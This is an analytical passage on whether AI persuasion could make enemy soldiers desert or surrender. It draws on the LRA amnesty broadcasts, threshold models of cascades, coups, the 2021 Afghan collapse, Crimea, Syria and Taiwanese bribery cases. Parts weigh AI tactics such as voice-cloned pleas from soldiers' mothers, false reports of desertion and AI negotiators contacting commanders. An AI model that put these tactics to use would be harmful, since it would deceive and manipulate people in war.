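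An AI cannot make soldiers unwilling to fight, but it might find those who already are. A paid army may have fewer such soldiers than the LRA. According to ArmyInform, about 76% of Russian prisoners had signed contracts, and 24% of all prisoners reported coercion or deception. In a survey of foreigners captured while fighting for Russia, only 1.7% said they had been forced to sign, though 20.9% said they had been deceived about the job, according to Stop Russian Recruiters' *Foreign Citizens in Russia's Army* (2026). Prisoners have a strong incentive to say they were forced, so 1.7% is strikingly low. Someone who signed up willingly may still change his mind at the front.

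An AI also cannot grant an amnesty. It can describe one, but the soldier will want to know whether the government has kept its word to others. More than 27,000 people had come home under Uganda's amnesty law, and some of them spoke on the radio to fighters who knew them. Still, *LRA "weaker than it has been in at least 20 years"* quotes researchers who found that the dangers of escape, and the stigma and poverty that followed it, discouraged many members from leaving. A better-worded promise would not give returning fighters jobs or make their neighbours forgive them.

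AI can imitate a voice from a short recording, so an attacker could fake a mother's plea for her soldier son to come home without involving her. Neither study tested a forgery like this. In the LRA broadcasts, the relatives were real and could keep their promise to take the fighter back. A fake plea might stir the same feelings, and that might be enough to make a soldier desert if he can leave within the hour.

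If he has more time, he may call her, or ask about something only she would know. Once he discovers the fake, he has good reason to doubt the rest of the offer, because the people promising him safety lied about his mother. He will probably tell his comrades, just as LRA members passed on what they heard on the radio. Their officers could then warn the whole army, and soldiers might hang up on their real mothers too.

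In January 2026 Ukraine's Ombudsman (2026) warned the families of prisoners and missing soldiers that Russian intelligence was running fake support groups on social media, and advised them to trust only state bodies.

How much a discovered fake hurts the attacker depends on what he wants. Someone who needs thirty guards to leave a bridge tonight may not care what their army believes tomorrow. A government that wants thousands of soldiers to surrender over a year needs them to keep believing its offer, so a discovered forgery would do it much more harm. It might do better to let real relatives make the appeal and use AI to answer the questions that follow. Advice drawn from returned LRA commanders, summarized by the Communication Initiative, also stresses personal contact and suggests local peace committees and religious leaders as a first point of contact. Unlike an AI, these are people whose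 identity a soldier can check and whom he may have known for years.

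## How a few departures become a collapse

Radio appeals drew people out of the Lord's Resistance Army alone or in pairs, and the group kept fighting. A force collapses only when departures cause more departures, which depends on what each soldier expects his comrades to do. A private conversation can give him reasons to leave, but it is a poor way to show him that others are leaving too.

### A bet on what comrades will do

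Under Lehmann and Zhukov's rule, a soldier who stays is betting that his unit will hold. If he puts the chance of that at *p*, and *b* is the benefit of holding, *c* the cost of fighting and *k* the cost of leaving, he fights as long as

*p* ≥ (*c* − *k*) / *b*

Suppose *b* = 10, *c* = 6 and *k* = 2. The cut-off is 0.4, so a soldier stays if he thinks the unit has at least a 40% chance of holding. If he fully believes an offer of safe passage and no longer fears punishment, *k* falls to 0 and the cut-off rises to 0.6. A soldier who puts the chance at 50% would then leave because of the offer. One who puts it at 30% would have left anyway, and one who puts it at 90% would still stay.

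A message could alter any of the four terms. The cut-off rises from 0.4 to 0.5 if doubt about the cause lowers *b* from 10 to 8, if a threat raises *c* from 6 to 7, or if a promise of decent treatment lowers *k* from 2 to 1. Any one of these shifts changes the decisions of only those soldiers whose *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

When a soldier hears that the neighboring company has left, his *p* falls but the cut-off stays the same. If his *p* drops from 0.45 to 0.35, it is now below the cut-off, so he leaves too.

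Doubt about whether the unit will hold also weakens the threat of punishment, because an army that has fallen apart cannot court-martial anyone. In the formal model in Lehmann and Zhukov's 2017 draft, the penalty for leaving can depend on whether the unit holds. Suppose the penalty is 2 if it holds and 0 if it breaks. Leaving is then worth −2*p* and fighting is worth 10*p* − 6, so fighting is at least as good as leaving only when *p* is at least 0.5, up from 0.4 when the penalty is 2 either way.

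### Thresholds and tipping points

Soldiers in the same unit have different fears and hopes, so some are ready to leave before others. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models how such differences affect what a group does. A person's threshold is the share of the group he would have to see act before he would act himself. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but the idea also applies to a strike or to walking out of a lecture.

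His example also applies to a company of 100 soldiers. One will leave even if nobody else does, another will leave once one comrade has gone, the next once two have gone, and so on up to a soldier who waits for 99. Each departure sets off the next until the company is empty. But if the soldier who was waiting for one departure is replaced by someone who waits for two, the first soldier leaves, nobody follows him, and 99 stay. The two companies would look almost the same in a survey of morale.

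The result for any group depends on *F*(*x*), the share of soldiers whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* has already left, the share gone after the next round is *F*(*r*), and departures stop when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

In a hypothetical division of 10,000 soldiers, thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20, and soldiers with a threshold of zero or below leave first. If the average threshold is 0.50, 0.6% of the division leaves in the first round and departures stop at 0.7%. With an average of 0.40, they stop at about 3%. With an average of 0.35, 4% leave in the first round and departures continue until 99.9% have gone. The tipping point is an average of about 0.355. Above it, each round of departures prompts fewer new ones until they stop, while below it, each round prompts enough to set off another until almost everyone has left.

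By an earlier, generous estimate, private AI conversations would get eighteen out of 10,000 soldiers to leave. The table shows what would happen if those eighteen left regardless of what anyone else did, and how many such soldiers it would take to make the whole division collapse.

| Average threshold | Departures with no campaign | Extra departures after a campaign persuades 18 | Number a campaign must persuade for a collapse |
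|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 70 | about 20 | about 1,680 |
| 0.40 | about 330 | about 28 | about 510 |
| 0.36 | about 830 | about 76 | about 57 |
| 0.35 | about 9,990 | hardly any | none |

The eighteen would determine whether the division collapsed only if the average threshold lay between 0.355 and about 0.357. The division would collapse without them if the average were lower, and they would bring a few others with them if it were higher.

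A message that made every soldier slightly readier to leave could do more than one that won over a few individuals. Lowering all thresholds by 0.01 would turn 830 departures into nearly 10,000 if the average threshold began at 0.36, but would add only about eleven if it began at 0.50. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay that reviews books on coups and conformity, points out that an argument often adds one supporter and leaves everyone else's threshold unchanged. This applies to private conversations that reach under 1% of a division. Nobody knows how to convert the opinion changes measured in AI experiments into changes in soldiers' thresholds.

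Thresholds also explain why two modest changes can have a larger effect together than separately. Suppose each soldier takes the share of comrades still in place as the chance that the unit will hold. A cut-off of 0.4 then means a threshold of 0.6, and the believed offer of safe passage lowers the threshold to 0.4. If these are the average thresholds and the spread stays the same, the offer raises departures from about 0.1% to 3%. If the soldiers also care slightly less about winning, so that *b* falls from 10 to 9, the average threshold drops to a third and the division collapses. Without the offer, the same fall in *b* leads hardly anyone to leave.

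A cascade can look like ordinary desertion to officers for most of its course. In the division with an average of 0.35, about 12% of soldiers have left after ten rounds and 22% after twenty, but 97% have left after twenty-five. Officers could still stop the cascade during the slow period by resting or moving the unit, if they realized what was happening. An attacker watching from outside would find it just as hard to tell a division heading for collapse from one that was steadily losing a few soldiers.

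Real units are small, so their behaviour is harder to predict. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 99%. By chance, 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% would have one starter but nobody willing to join just one person. So about half the crowds would have at most one rioter, while everyone could riot in others from the same city. In an army, the same campaign might lead everyone in one company to leave and nobody in the next.

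Soldiers also pay more attention to friends than to strangers. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 people out of 100 have joined. If he counts friends double, and 15 of his 20 friends are among the 48, he perceives the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But adding friendships to the crowd with evenly spread thresholds usually reduced the riot from 100 people to one. In that crowd, each person who joins is just enough to bring in the next, so the riot can stop when people give more weight to their friends than to the rest of the crowd. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. For example, a soldier who leaves on impulse after a bad phone call may prompt others to follow when the departures would otherwise have stopped.

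### Guessing what others will do

In Granovetter's model, people can see how many others have acted, but soldiers often have to guess from signs such as a gap at roll call or a trench that has stopped firing. Economists study decisions made under this kind of uncertainty with global games, in which people gain by acting together but each has only a noisy private signal about the situation. Lehmann and Zhukov use a global game to model an army's resolve, which they define as the largest share of its soldiers it can lose and still fight.

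If every soldier knew the army's resolve exactly, the theory often could not predict what they would do, because each would do whatever he expected the others to do. It can make a prediction when each soldier has only his own imprecise impression of that resolve. A soldier torn between fighting and leaving does not know whether his impression is gloomier than his comrades', so he treats every share of leavers, from none to all, as equally likely. If the army can survive losing up to 40% of its soldiers, he puts its chance of holding at 40%.

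With the first payoffs above, his cut-off is 40%. An army of such soldiers collapses if its resolve is below 0.4 and holds if it is higher. If the soldiers believe an offer of safe passage, the army needs a resolve of 0.6 to hold. The appendix to the 2017 draft gives the required resolve as one minus the cut-off, but that does not fit the draft's payoffs, because making fighting worse for soldiers would then make an army more likely to hold. The result also requires that soldiers' own impressions are accurate and that public news does not outweigh them. When public news does outweigh them, both outcomes become possible again, so a single event that everyone hears about can determine whether an army collapses or holds.

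A campaign that persuades a few soldiers to leave and then stalls could even strengthen the army. In Lehmann and Zhukov's model, when soldiers learn that some comrades have left, but not how many, and see the army still fighting, they conclude that it is tougher than they had thought. If they learn that many have left, they become more likely to leave themselves.

### Does surrender spread from battle to battle?

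Lehmann and Zhukov tested whether more soldiers surrendered when others had done so earlier in the same war, using data on 597 battles in 82 wars between states from 1939 to 2011. They made a separate record for each army and each opponent it faced in a battle, 1,720 in all. They counted earlier prisoners from the same army and, separately, earlier prisoners whom the same opponent had taken from other armies. They gave more weight to recent battles in one set of calculations and to nearby battles in another.

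When surrenders in an army's earlier battles were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in its current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher on a logarithmic scale (margin of error 0.21 to 0.32). The figure was 0.24 for earlier surrenders by other armies to the same opponent. For an average summer battle fought by the Soviet army in the Second World War, the model predicts about 69,000 prisoners if there were no recent surrenders, and about 297,000 if 300,000 soldiers had recently been taken prisoner, roughly the Soviet loss at Smolensk in 1941.

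Lehmann and Zhukov considered ten other explanations, including training, ideology, friendship within units and the balance of power. They could not measure all of these directly, but compared battles within the same war and allowed for fixed differences between armies. Attackers surrendered less than defenders, and larger battles produced more prisoners. Conscription, the type of government and local superiority in numbers had no clear effect. With the full set of controls, the figure for earlier surrenders in the same army fell from 0.27 to 0.21. When they gave more weight to nearby battles instead of recent ones, the figure fell to 0.09, barely distinguishable from zero.

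Defeat could account for part of this pattern. Soldiers may surrender because their side is losing, and earlier surrenders may just be a sign of that. Lehmann and Zhukov checked by replacing past surrenders with past casualties, and then with the ratio of enemy losses to losses on the soldiers' own side. Neither had a statistically significant effect. But the estimate for the loss ratio was 0.10, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.22, a range that includes the 0.21 for past surrenders. They also did not report a test that included both past surrenders and the loss ratio.

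Surrenders can follow one another without any imitation. An enemy who has learned to encircle armies will take many prisoners in battle after battle, even if no soldier hears about the earlier surrenders. The number of prisoners was also missing from more than half of the 1,720 records. Lehmann and Zhukov count the D-Day landings as one battle, so their data cannot show whether ten soldiers leaving a platoon prompt an eleventh to leave. They acknowledge that they do not explain how surrender starts within a battle.

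In their data, earlier surrenders in the same army had no discernible effect if the enemy had not ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners. Soldiers may follow others into captivity only if they expect to survive it. More soldiers also surrendered after senior officers in their army had recently done so. To start a chain of surrenders, a campaign therefore needs a precedent that soldiers know about and an enemy they are willing to surrender to. Eighteen people who slip away from a division at night may not set such a precedent, especially if their officers record them as missing.

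### What a private message cannot tell a soldier

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* explains why joint action depends on common knowledge. If each person will take part only when others do, each must receive the message "Let's all participate" and also know that the others have received it.

Imagine a platoon of thirty in which every soldier would leave if he expected ten others to go. An enemy chatbot separately persuades all thirty that the war is lost. Each soldier now wants to leave but believes he is the only one, so the whole platoon stays. The chatbot could tell each soldier that the others agree, but he would have only the enemy's word for it. It could also collect promises from soldiers to leave once enough others had promised, but each promise would give a stranger evidence that could convict the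 soldier who made it.

The soldiers do not need perfect certainty. Strict common knowledge involves an endless chain of people knowing what others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* discusses doubts about whether anyone can attain it, along with a weaker version in which people are only confident enough about one another. A soldier is confident enough when *p* has fallen below his cut-off. Private messages might lower it that far if he trusted the sender, or if he talked to his comrades and found that they had been having the same conversations. In the second case he is relying on his comrades' honesty, and the AI has only given them something to discuss.

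Coups show how differently a public message works. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains this as a situation where each person has an incentive to do what others are doing. Officers want to avoid fighting one another or ending up on the losing side, so what they expect their colleagues to do matters more than which side they prefer.

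Coup plotters seize radio stations so that every officer hears their announcement at the same moment and knows that the others have heard it too. They announce that they have already won instead of asking for help, because an officer who doubts the claim may still go along if he expects others to believe it. According to *Power Lies Trembling*, Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers, partly because the government had broadcast warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate. Those broadcasts made the government look weak to soldiers who had no idea how much support Rawlings had.

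Singh gives Venezuela as an example of a message that failed for lack of a shared audience. On the morning of 30 April 2019, the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on officers in a video to turn against President Nicolás Maduro. The uprising fizzled within twelve hours and the military did not defect (Sabatini, *In Venezuela, Waiting for Guaidó*, 2019). In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explained that a commander who saw Guaidó's tweet could not know how many other officers had seen it. Most would avoid following Guaidó's account, because that could mark them as traitors. The soldiers behind Guaidó in the video were also of low rank, so their presence proved little.

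A private chat has the same weakness to a greater degree. An officer can at least see that a tweet exists, but nobody can look up what an AI has told the soldier in the next bunk. The advantage of a chat over a tweet or a broadcast is that a soldier can answer it without showing his comrades or officers that he is interested, as long as nobody searches his phone. Private conversations may therefore help an attacker find people who are ready to leave but do little to get them to leave together. An attacker could try adding a broadcast, but then the broadcast, rather than the chats, would coordinate the departures.

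Who speaks also matters in a coup. During Turkey's failed coup of 2016, the plotters had a newsreader read an unsigned statement. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers’ Handbook*, Singh says that a general who shows his face is more convincing, because people assume he would take that risk only if he expected to win. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. An AI system has nothing to lose by making an announcement, so soldiers can infer little from its confidence about who will win.

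A public appeal to defect can also backfire. If it fails, everyone sees that nobody responded, and each soldier has more reason to expect the others to stay loyal. *Communication Technology and Protest* (2020) similarly concludes that making complaints about a government more public may raise or lower protest, because it can reveal that the regime is more popular than people thought, but that information about when, where and how to protest nearly always increases it. An AI can give a soldier such practical details in conversation, but a soldier who receives them alone still does not know how many comrades will turn up.

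The comparison with coups has limits. *Power Lies Trembling* notes that Singh explains past coups well but offers few predictions that could prove him wrong. A coup also depends on a small number of people. In the model Capozza proposes in *When Coups Win*, control of weapons, a position of command and closeness to the centre of power matter, and extra people without these add nothing. Mass desertion, by contrast, needs many people, and a deserter can walk home without deciding who should govern. He may still watch whether his comrades leave, because a search party looking for hundreds of people is less likely to find him.

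Soldiers learn more from a surrender they can see than from a chat or a broadcast. Suppose the platoon at the bridge walks across with its hands up, and the enemy holds its fire. The company on the next hill sees the platoon go, and each soldier there knows that the others saw it too. They also see that the enemy has kept its promise, at least so far, so *p* and *k* fall together. News that garrisons had negotiated their surrender helped bring down the Afghan army in 2021 in much the same way. But an attacker cannot produce such a surrender on demand, and only people nearby can see it. A video reaches more soldiers, though each may watch it alone and wonder whether an AI made it.

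### False reports that others are leaving

If real departures are scarce, an attacker can invent some. During the 2011 uprising against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, media around the world repeated a rumour that his family had fled to London. The rumour was false, according to the HKU Bulletin (2018), a University of Hong Kong magazine. It inspired the mathematical model of rumours and revolutions in *The Power of Whispers* (Lu, Suen and Chen, 2013). In the model, people who cannot talk to one another discount wild rumours. But when they can discuss a rumour, it may draw more people into a revolt than news that everybody trusts, because the discussion shows them what others think of the regime.

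A chatbot that tells thirty soldiers the same false story in private cannot count on that effect unless they discuss the story among themselves. But soldiers who discuss it can also discover that it is false. An attacker who tells each of two companies that the other has left needs both to act before either looks across the road or uses the radio. Their army can also spread its own stories. Edmond (2007) shows in another model that a regime can improve its chances of survival by manipulating information, even when citizens are perfectly rational and know that it does so.

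A false report of desertion can succeed if it becomes true before anyone checks it. Singh says that coups happen within hours, and a false claim of support becomes true if it brings over the first few units in that time. A lie that a neighbouring company has deserted might work the same way during one confused night, when soldiers have lost contact with headquarters and already expect the worst. It is much less likely to work over weeks in a trench where the supposed deserters still answer the radio.

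A false report that soldiers see through can discredit true ones from the same source, as a forged plea from a soldier's mother can. Nobody seems to have measured this in an army, but an example shows how much a trusted report can matter. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that the next company has left. His own unit will hold with probability 0.8 if that company is still there and 0.2 if it has left, so *p*, the overall chance that his unit holds, is 0.68. His cut-off is 0.4, so he stays. He then gets a report that the company has left, from a sender he thinks would report this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The chance that the company has left rises to 69%, *p* falls to 0.38, and he leaves.

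Now suppose he learns that the sender reports departures just as often when there have been none. The report then gives him no information, and *p* stays at 0.68. If the company really does leave a month later and the sender tells him at once, he still stays where he is until he hears it from someone else.

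## Surrenders arranged with commanders

An officer may be able to order a surrender that other units can see, which is hard to achieve by persuading soldiers one at a time. In 2021 the Taliban made deals with officers across Afghanistan, and a government force that officially had about 300,000 members collapsed in about four months.

Persuading one commander can remove hundreds of soldiers at once. Suppose an attacker talks to all 20,000 soldiers in fifty battalions of 400, and each soldier has a 2% chance of leaving. About 400 leave, eight from each battalion, and all fifty battalions carry on. If the attacker talks only to the fifty commanders, and each has a 2% chance of surrendering his battalion, the expected loss is also 400 soldiers, but there is a 64% chance that at least one whole battalion goes at once, along with its weapons and the ground it held. A commander may be harder to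 persuade than a private, but with only fifty to talk to, the attacker can spend months on each.

Such a surrender works only if soldiers follow their commander, and many Afghan police were more loyal to a local strongman than to the government. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, gives an example from Uruzgan province. After the province's police chief died in 2015, tribal elders asked President Ashraf Ghani to appoint the chief's brother. Ghani refused, and over the following months nearly 200 security posts fell to the Taliban as police switched sides.

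### How an outpost changed hands

*Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender*, a New York Times report published in the Irish Times, describes a Taliban siege of seven outposts in the eastern province of Laghman in early May 2021, as American troops began to leave. The men inside were short of food and ammunition, and some police had gone five months without pay. Village elders told them to surrender or die. Different elders negotiated with each commander, and after ten days of talks at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and went safely to the provincial centre.

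The Taliban had special committees to arrange surrenders. Once fighters had cut off an outpost, committee members or military leaders phoned its commander, and sometimes his family. Major Imam Shah Zafari, a district police chief in Wardak province, said they called him more than ten times before he surrendered on 11 May. The Taliban gave him a ride home to Kabul. A committee member then phoned to say that the government would not imprison him, because the Taliban had enough influence in the government to get him released.

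The Taliban also wanted to make sure that soldiers who surrendered did not return to fight. In several cases they filmed each man promising not to rejoin the security forces before giving him about $130 and civilian clothes. They also recorded his phone number and the names of his relatives, and threatened to kill him if he broke his promise. They had some reason to worry, since Laghman's governor said that 60 of the police who had surrendered were ready to retake the outposts.

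Wahidullah Zindani, who commanded a nine-man outpost nearby, refused to surrender to the Taliban commander who kept phoning him. Four days after he spoke to reporters, the Taliban overran the outpost, killed one officer and captured Zindani and the others. They released a video in which a Taliban commander mocked a wounded defender for writing on Facebook that he would never give up the post. Other commanders could now compare Zindani's fate with Zafari's.

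### From outposts to provincial capitals

The deals started in villages in early 2020, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald. The United States had signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha that February to withdraw its troops. The Taliban offered money in exchange for weapons, though Afghan officials often described the deals as ceasefires. Euronews (2021) reports that the Taliban also spent months building relationships with junior officials and tribal elders. In RUSI's *Collapse and Conquest* (2021), the researcher Antonio Giustozzi says the Taliban "contacted everyone", offering money and later appointments.

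The table uses figures from SIGAR, the two newspaper reports and two studies of the collapse, *Menace, Negotiation, Attack* (Clark 2021) and *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (Schroden 2021).

| Period | What the Taliban gained | Part that bargaining played |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 to April 2021 | Village posts, then some district positions | Money for weapons |
| May 2021 | At least 26 outposts and bases and four district centres, in four provinces | Elders negotiated after sieges |
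| 1 May to 14 July 2021 | 197 district centres, most of them from mid-June | Deals in some places, fighting in others |
| 6 to 15 August 2021 | All but one of the 34 provincial capitals | Deals with governors and generals, after heavy fighting around many cities |

As the deals reached more senior officials, each one affected more people. In Herat, a western city that had held off attacks for weeks, the governor and top security officials resigned after one night of negotiation, along with hundreds of troops. An interior ministry officer in Kabul told the Washington Post that he was ashamed, and asked what a small person like him should do if a senior official gave up.

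Deals also endangered units that had not made one. At a border crossing in Kandahar province, a commander ordered his men not to fire. The border police surrendered at once, leaving a special forces unit on its own. Its members expected the Taliban to kill them if they surrendered, so they changed into civilian clothes and fled. A former senior official told SIGAR that unpaid police elsewhere left their posts after the Taliban forgave them and gave them 5,000 afghanis (about $60) for travel. Nearby soldiers assumed the police had made a deal and ran too.

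The effect could be very fast. In van Bijlert's *Afghanistan's Conflict in 2021 (1)*, a collection of interviews about how each place fell, a former official describes the last day in Kunar province. At ten in the morning on 14 August, the governor's office learned that three districts had surrendered after negotiations. The governor left in a convoy of armoured cars, taking the money for salaries, and the provincial capital fell at noon. *Afghan troops sought safety in numbers*, published in The Conversation, describes the national collapse as a cascade of such surrenders.

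### Why commanders accepted

It is hard to tell how much of Afghanistan fell by agreement. *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)*, from the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group that covered the war closely, gives negotiation a major role but also stresses violence and intimidation. SIGAR writes that the network concluded that most provinces fell through deals, but in van Bijlert's collection, which the network published, an almost identical statement comes from a single activist describing the fall of Ghor's capital. Van Bijlert summarizes the collection's 42 interviews, from 26 provinces, as showing that the mix of resistance, surrender and negotiation differed in every area.

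Many units fought hard. In June the Taliban killed 24 commandos who had gone to retake a district in the north, and soldiers in a neighbouring district fought for days until their ammunition ran out. Some residents told van Bijlert's researchers that Kabul had ordered the army to withdraw. A few had held government posts, but others were repeating what they had heard, and the Taliban were spreading false stories of secret deals to hand over territory.

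SIGAR's *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), an interim report, called the American decision to withdraw the single most important factor in the collapse. The timing supports this, because the Taliban had sought defectors for years without causing mass defection from the army. Their leader ruled out pardons for government officials in 2006, but the movement had rules for accepting defectors by 2010 and a commission to recruit them by 2012. By 2021 commanders had much less reason to think they could hold out.

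When elders told outposts that no reinforcements were coming, they were often right. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, but the United States scaled back its air support after the Doha agreement. The Afghan air force depended on foreign contractors to repair most of its aircraft, and Schroden reports that the number of contractors fell by 75% between April and June 2021. The share of Black Hawk helicopters fit to fly dropped from 77% to 39%. Because the Taliban had cut many roads, some bases relied on those aircraft for food and ammunition. A local teacher in Ghazni province said that besieged soldiers there drank rainwater.

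Unpaid wages made the money more tempting. Police at the Kandahar front told the Washington Post that they had gone six to nine months without pay. One police commander remembered that the Taliban had been offering $150 to anyone who surrendered, and asked the reporter how much they were offering now.

The president's decisions, including late changes of leadership, also weakened the government's forces, according to the Afghanistan Analysts Network (2022), which interviewed more than 40 politicians and officials. Few Afghans had chosen his government. *A Study of International Engagement in Afghanistan in the Period 2015-2021* (Shapour, Ruttig and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than a fifth of registered voters took part in the 2019 presidential election, and that opposition politicians had approached the Taliban for separate deals even before the vote.

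The withdrawal and the shortages were probably enough to defeat the government eventually. The government held 217 of 407 districts in late 2017 and only 129 in April 2021. Schroden had predicted that without American support the Taliban would have a slight military advantage that would grow, but he expected the army to defend the cities and was shocked when they fell so quickly. The bargains help explain that speed, because they let the Taliban take many places without storming them. Ruttig and Sadat report in *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat* that 11 of the 14 districts in Paktia province fell within six days, although more than 1,000 government and allied fighters were defending the province.

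Some soldiers wanted a deal before anyone had persuaded them. Schroden cites a report from April 2021 that soldiers in Helmand province had tried to negotiate their way out of a base. The Taliban would let them leave unharmed only if they left their weapons behind. But hardship did not always lead to surrender, as Zindani's refusal shows. Clark found that government forces and strong local militias in the east were still holding off the Taliban in mid-July.

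These explanations rely heavily on former officials and officers, who have reason to blame the Americans or one another. The US defence and state departments mostly declined to answer SIGAR's questions, and the defence department disputed some of its conclusions. A Pentagon panel was still preparing a report in April 2026, according to KabulNow (2026). The Afghanistan War Commission, which reports to Congress, expects to finish in August 2027.

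### Crimea in 2014 and Syria in 2024

Russia won over the head of Ukraine's navy in Crimea, but his officers did not follow him at first. In late February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled Kyiv, Russian soldiers without insignia took over the peninsula and surrounded Ukrainian bases. On 2 March Rear Admiral Denys Berezovsky, whom the new government had put in charge of the navy a day earlier, publicly swore allegiance to Crimea's pro-Russian authorities. He urged officers at naval headquarters to join him, and they refused. He had probably had little time to earn their trust.

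Most of the bargaining took place at individual bases, where Russian forces told Ukrainians they could leave safely or stay and join the Russian military. The two defence ministries also agreed a truce that lasted until 21 March. Russian troops stormed several of the remaining bases, and Kyiv ordered a withdrawal on 24 March. The next day Ukraine's acting defence minister said that about 6,500 of the 18,800 service members and relatives in Crimea had asked to leave.

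Some of the other two thirds were relatives and others left the service, so not all of them were defectors. Flight explains little of this, because the people who stayed did not have to go anywhere. Many had homes and families in Crimea, and years of neglect had left Ukraine's forces weak. The new government in Kyiv was also slow to tell its troops there whether to fight or leave.

In Syria, flight seems to have mattered more than bargaining. Rebels captured Aleppo by 1 December 2024, Hama on 5 December and Homs on 7 December, and President Bashar al-Assad's government fell the next day, according to the EUAA. Mugtama's *4 Key Factors That Led to the Collapse of the Syrian Army* says the rebels persuaded armed groups west of Aleppo to stand aside and negotiated with local groups in two towns near Hama, but it cites unnamed reports, so this is weak evidence. A Syrian commander told Middle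 East Eye that one of Assad's officers had killed an Iranian general in Aleppo, but Iran's Revolutionary Guard blamed the rebels.

Retreat and confusion are better documented. Syria Revisited's *Those Who Fought and Those Who Fled* describes the army abandoning positions in the east from 5 December. The next day more than 500 soldiers and officers from southern units defected, and every base of the 15th Division in Suwayda province surrendered after brief clashes. Army documents in Daraj's *Strategic Redeployment or Retreat* show two special forces battalions pulling back to an airport near Hama and then losing contact. The documents describe the move as a redeployment and contain no sign that anyone had bought the battalions off.

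The army had been decaying for years. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* blames corruption, desertion, a shortage of soldiers and dependence on foreign forces. According to Chatham House's *What next for Syria, Assad and HTS?* (2024), conscripts were demoralized and reluctant to fight, and the Russian and Lebanese allies who had helped keep Assad in power had weakened. As in Afghanistan, soldiers had learned to rely on outside help that no longer came. Because the army was already fleeing, the rebels had less need to negotiate for each base.

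### Why anyone would believe the promise

A soldier who gives up his rifle can no longer punish the enemy for breaking a promise. This is a commitment problem, in which one side benefits from making a promise now but may have reason to break it later. The promise becomes a credible guarantee if breaking it would harm the enemy enough.

Suppose killing a surrendered garrison is worth *g* to the victors, perhaps as revenge or because dead soldiers cannot fight again. If the news would make *n* other garrisons fight instead of surrendering, and each fight would cost the victors *s*, they have reason to keep their word as long as

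*n* × *s* > *g*

With *g* = 10 and *s* = 2, the victors would lose more than they gained by killing the men while twenty garrisons were still deciding, because the loss would be 20 × 2 = 40 and the gain only 10. When only three garrisons are left, the loss falls to 6, and the men can no longer rely on the promise. An officer who surrenders early faces this danger too, because the victors still know who he is when the war ends.

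Afghanistan provides some evidence of this. A lecturer in Badghis province told van Bijlert's researchers that Taliban fighters killed 10 to 12 people in the provincial capital after announcing an amnesty. Taliban promises of amnesty were already unreliable during the war. Clark heard that the Taliban had sent some surrendered soldiers home with money but had shot or imprisoned others. Taimikasha (2023) writes in *Taliban's False Amnesty* that revenge killings, including of people who had surrendered, were rising in the weeks before the takeover.

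In Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, soldiers and police with letters of forgiveness later fired on the Taliban from their homes. The Taliban knew their addresses and arrested them. A local health worker heard that about a hundred officers were killed. The deaths show how dangerous it is for the other side to have a list of where surrendered men live. These men had started fighting again, so the letters may still have protected those who did not.

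Commanders kept surrendering anyway, perhaps because a promise only has to be better than the alternative. A man who thinks he has a 60% chance of dying if he fights may accept a 20% chance of being killed after he surrenders. Elders also helped by vouching for the offer. One elder in Laghman said that nothing was in writing and that he and the others had given their word. They lived in the area and would have had to face the families of any men killed after surrendering. Laghman's governor, however, said that many elders were handpicked Taliban supporters.

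Recruiters working for China have paid Taiwanese officers in advance to surrender. In 2023 a Taiwanese court sentenced an army colonel, Hsiang Te-en, to seven and a half years in prison. He had accepted NT$560,000, about $18,000, and posed in uniform with a written pledge to serve China. In another case, which ended in convictions in 2024, soldiers recorded a video saying they would surrender to China's army.

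China cannot force an officer to keep such a pledge in a war, but it can threaten to expose him, much as the Taliban could use filmed promises. That threat may not be enough, because an officer who has taken the money could still fight if Taiwan seems likely to win, or confess in return for a lighter sentence. The cases show that a few officers will sell a promise, but not how many would act on it. China could still gain from publishing the pledges at the start of an invasion, because soldiers might wonder which other commanders had signed one.

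### What an AI negotiator could do

An AI system could take over much of the committees' routine work. It could contact hundreds of commanders at once and keep talking to each for months. A foreign army without local contacts could use it to negotiate in the right language and dialect. It could also record what it had offered each garrison, so that neighbouring commanders did not discover that one had been promised more than the other.

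The Taliban arranged surrenders without AI. They had phone numbers, relatives on both sides and elders who could walk up to an outpost, so AI would have saved them time but probably would not have changed the outcome. It would help most where the attacker has a strong army but few contacts on the other side. Even then, a commander may refuse to talk. Some in Laghman stopped speaking to elders or Taliban negotiators because the calls were so effective. A government could also use AI to pose as the enemy and test its officers' loyalty. After the first arrests, other officers would have good reason to ignore real offers.

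A harder problem is that an AI cannot credibly guarantee safety by itself, because it has no reputation in the village and does not control the soldiers who will meet the surrendering unit. The state or armed group behind it could provide the guarantee instead. Zafari had to believe that the Taliban would keep their fighters from harming him, even if he didn't trust the committee member on the phone. An AI speaking for the Taliban could pass on the same promise. A commander could check whether the AI really spoke for the army outside by seeing whether a promised ceasefire began on time.

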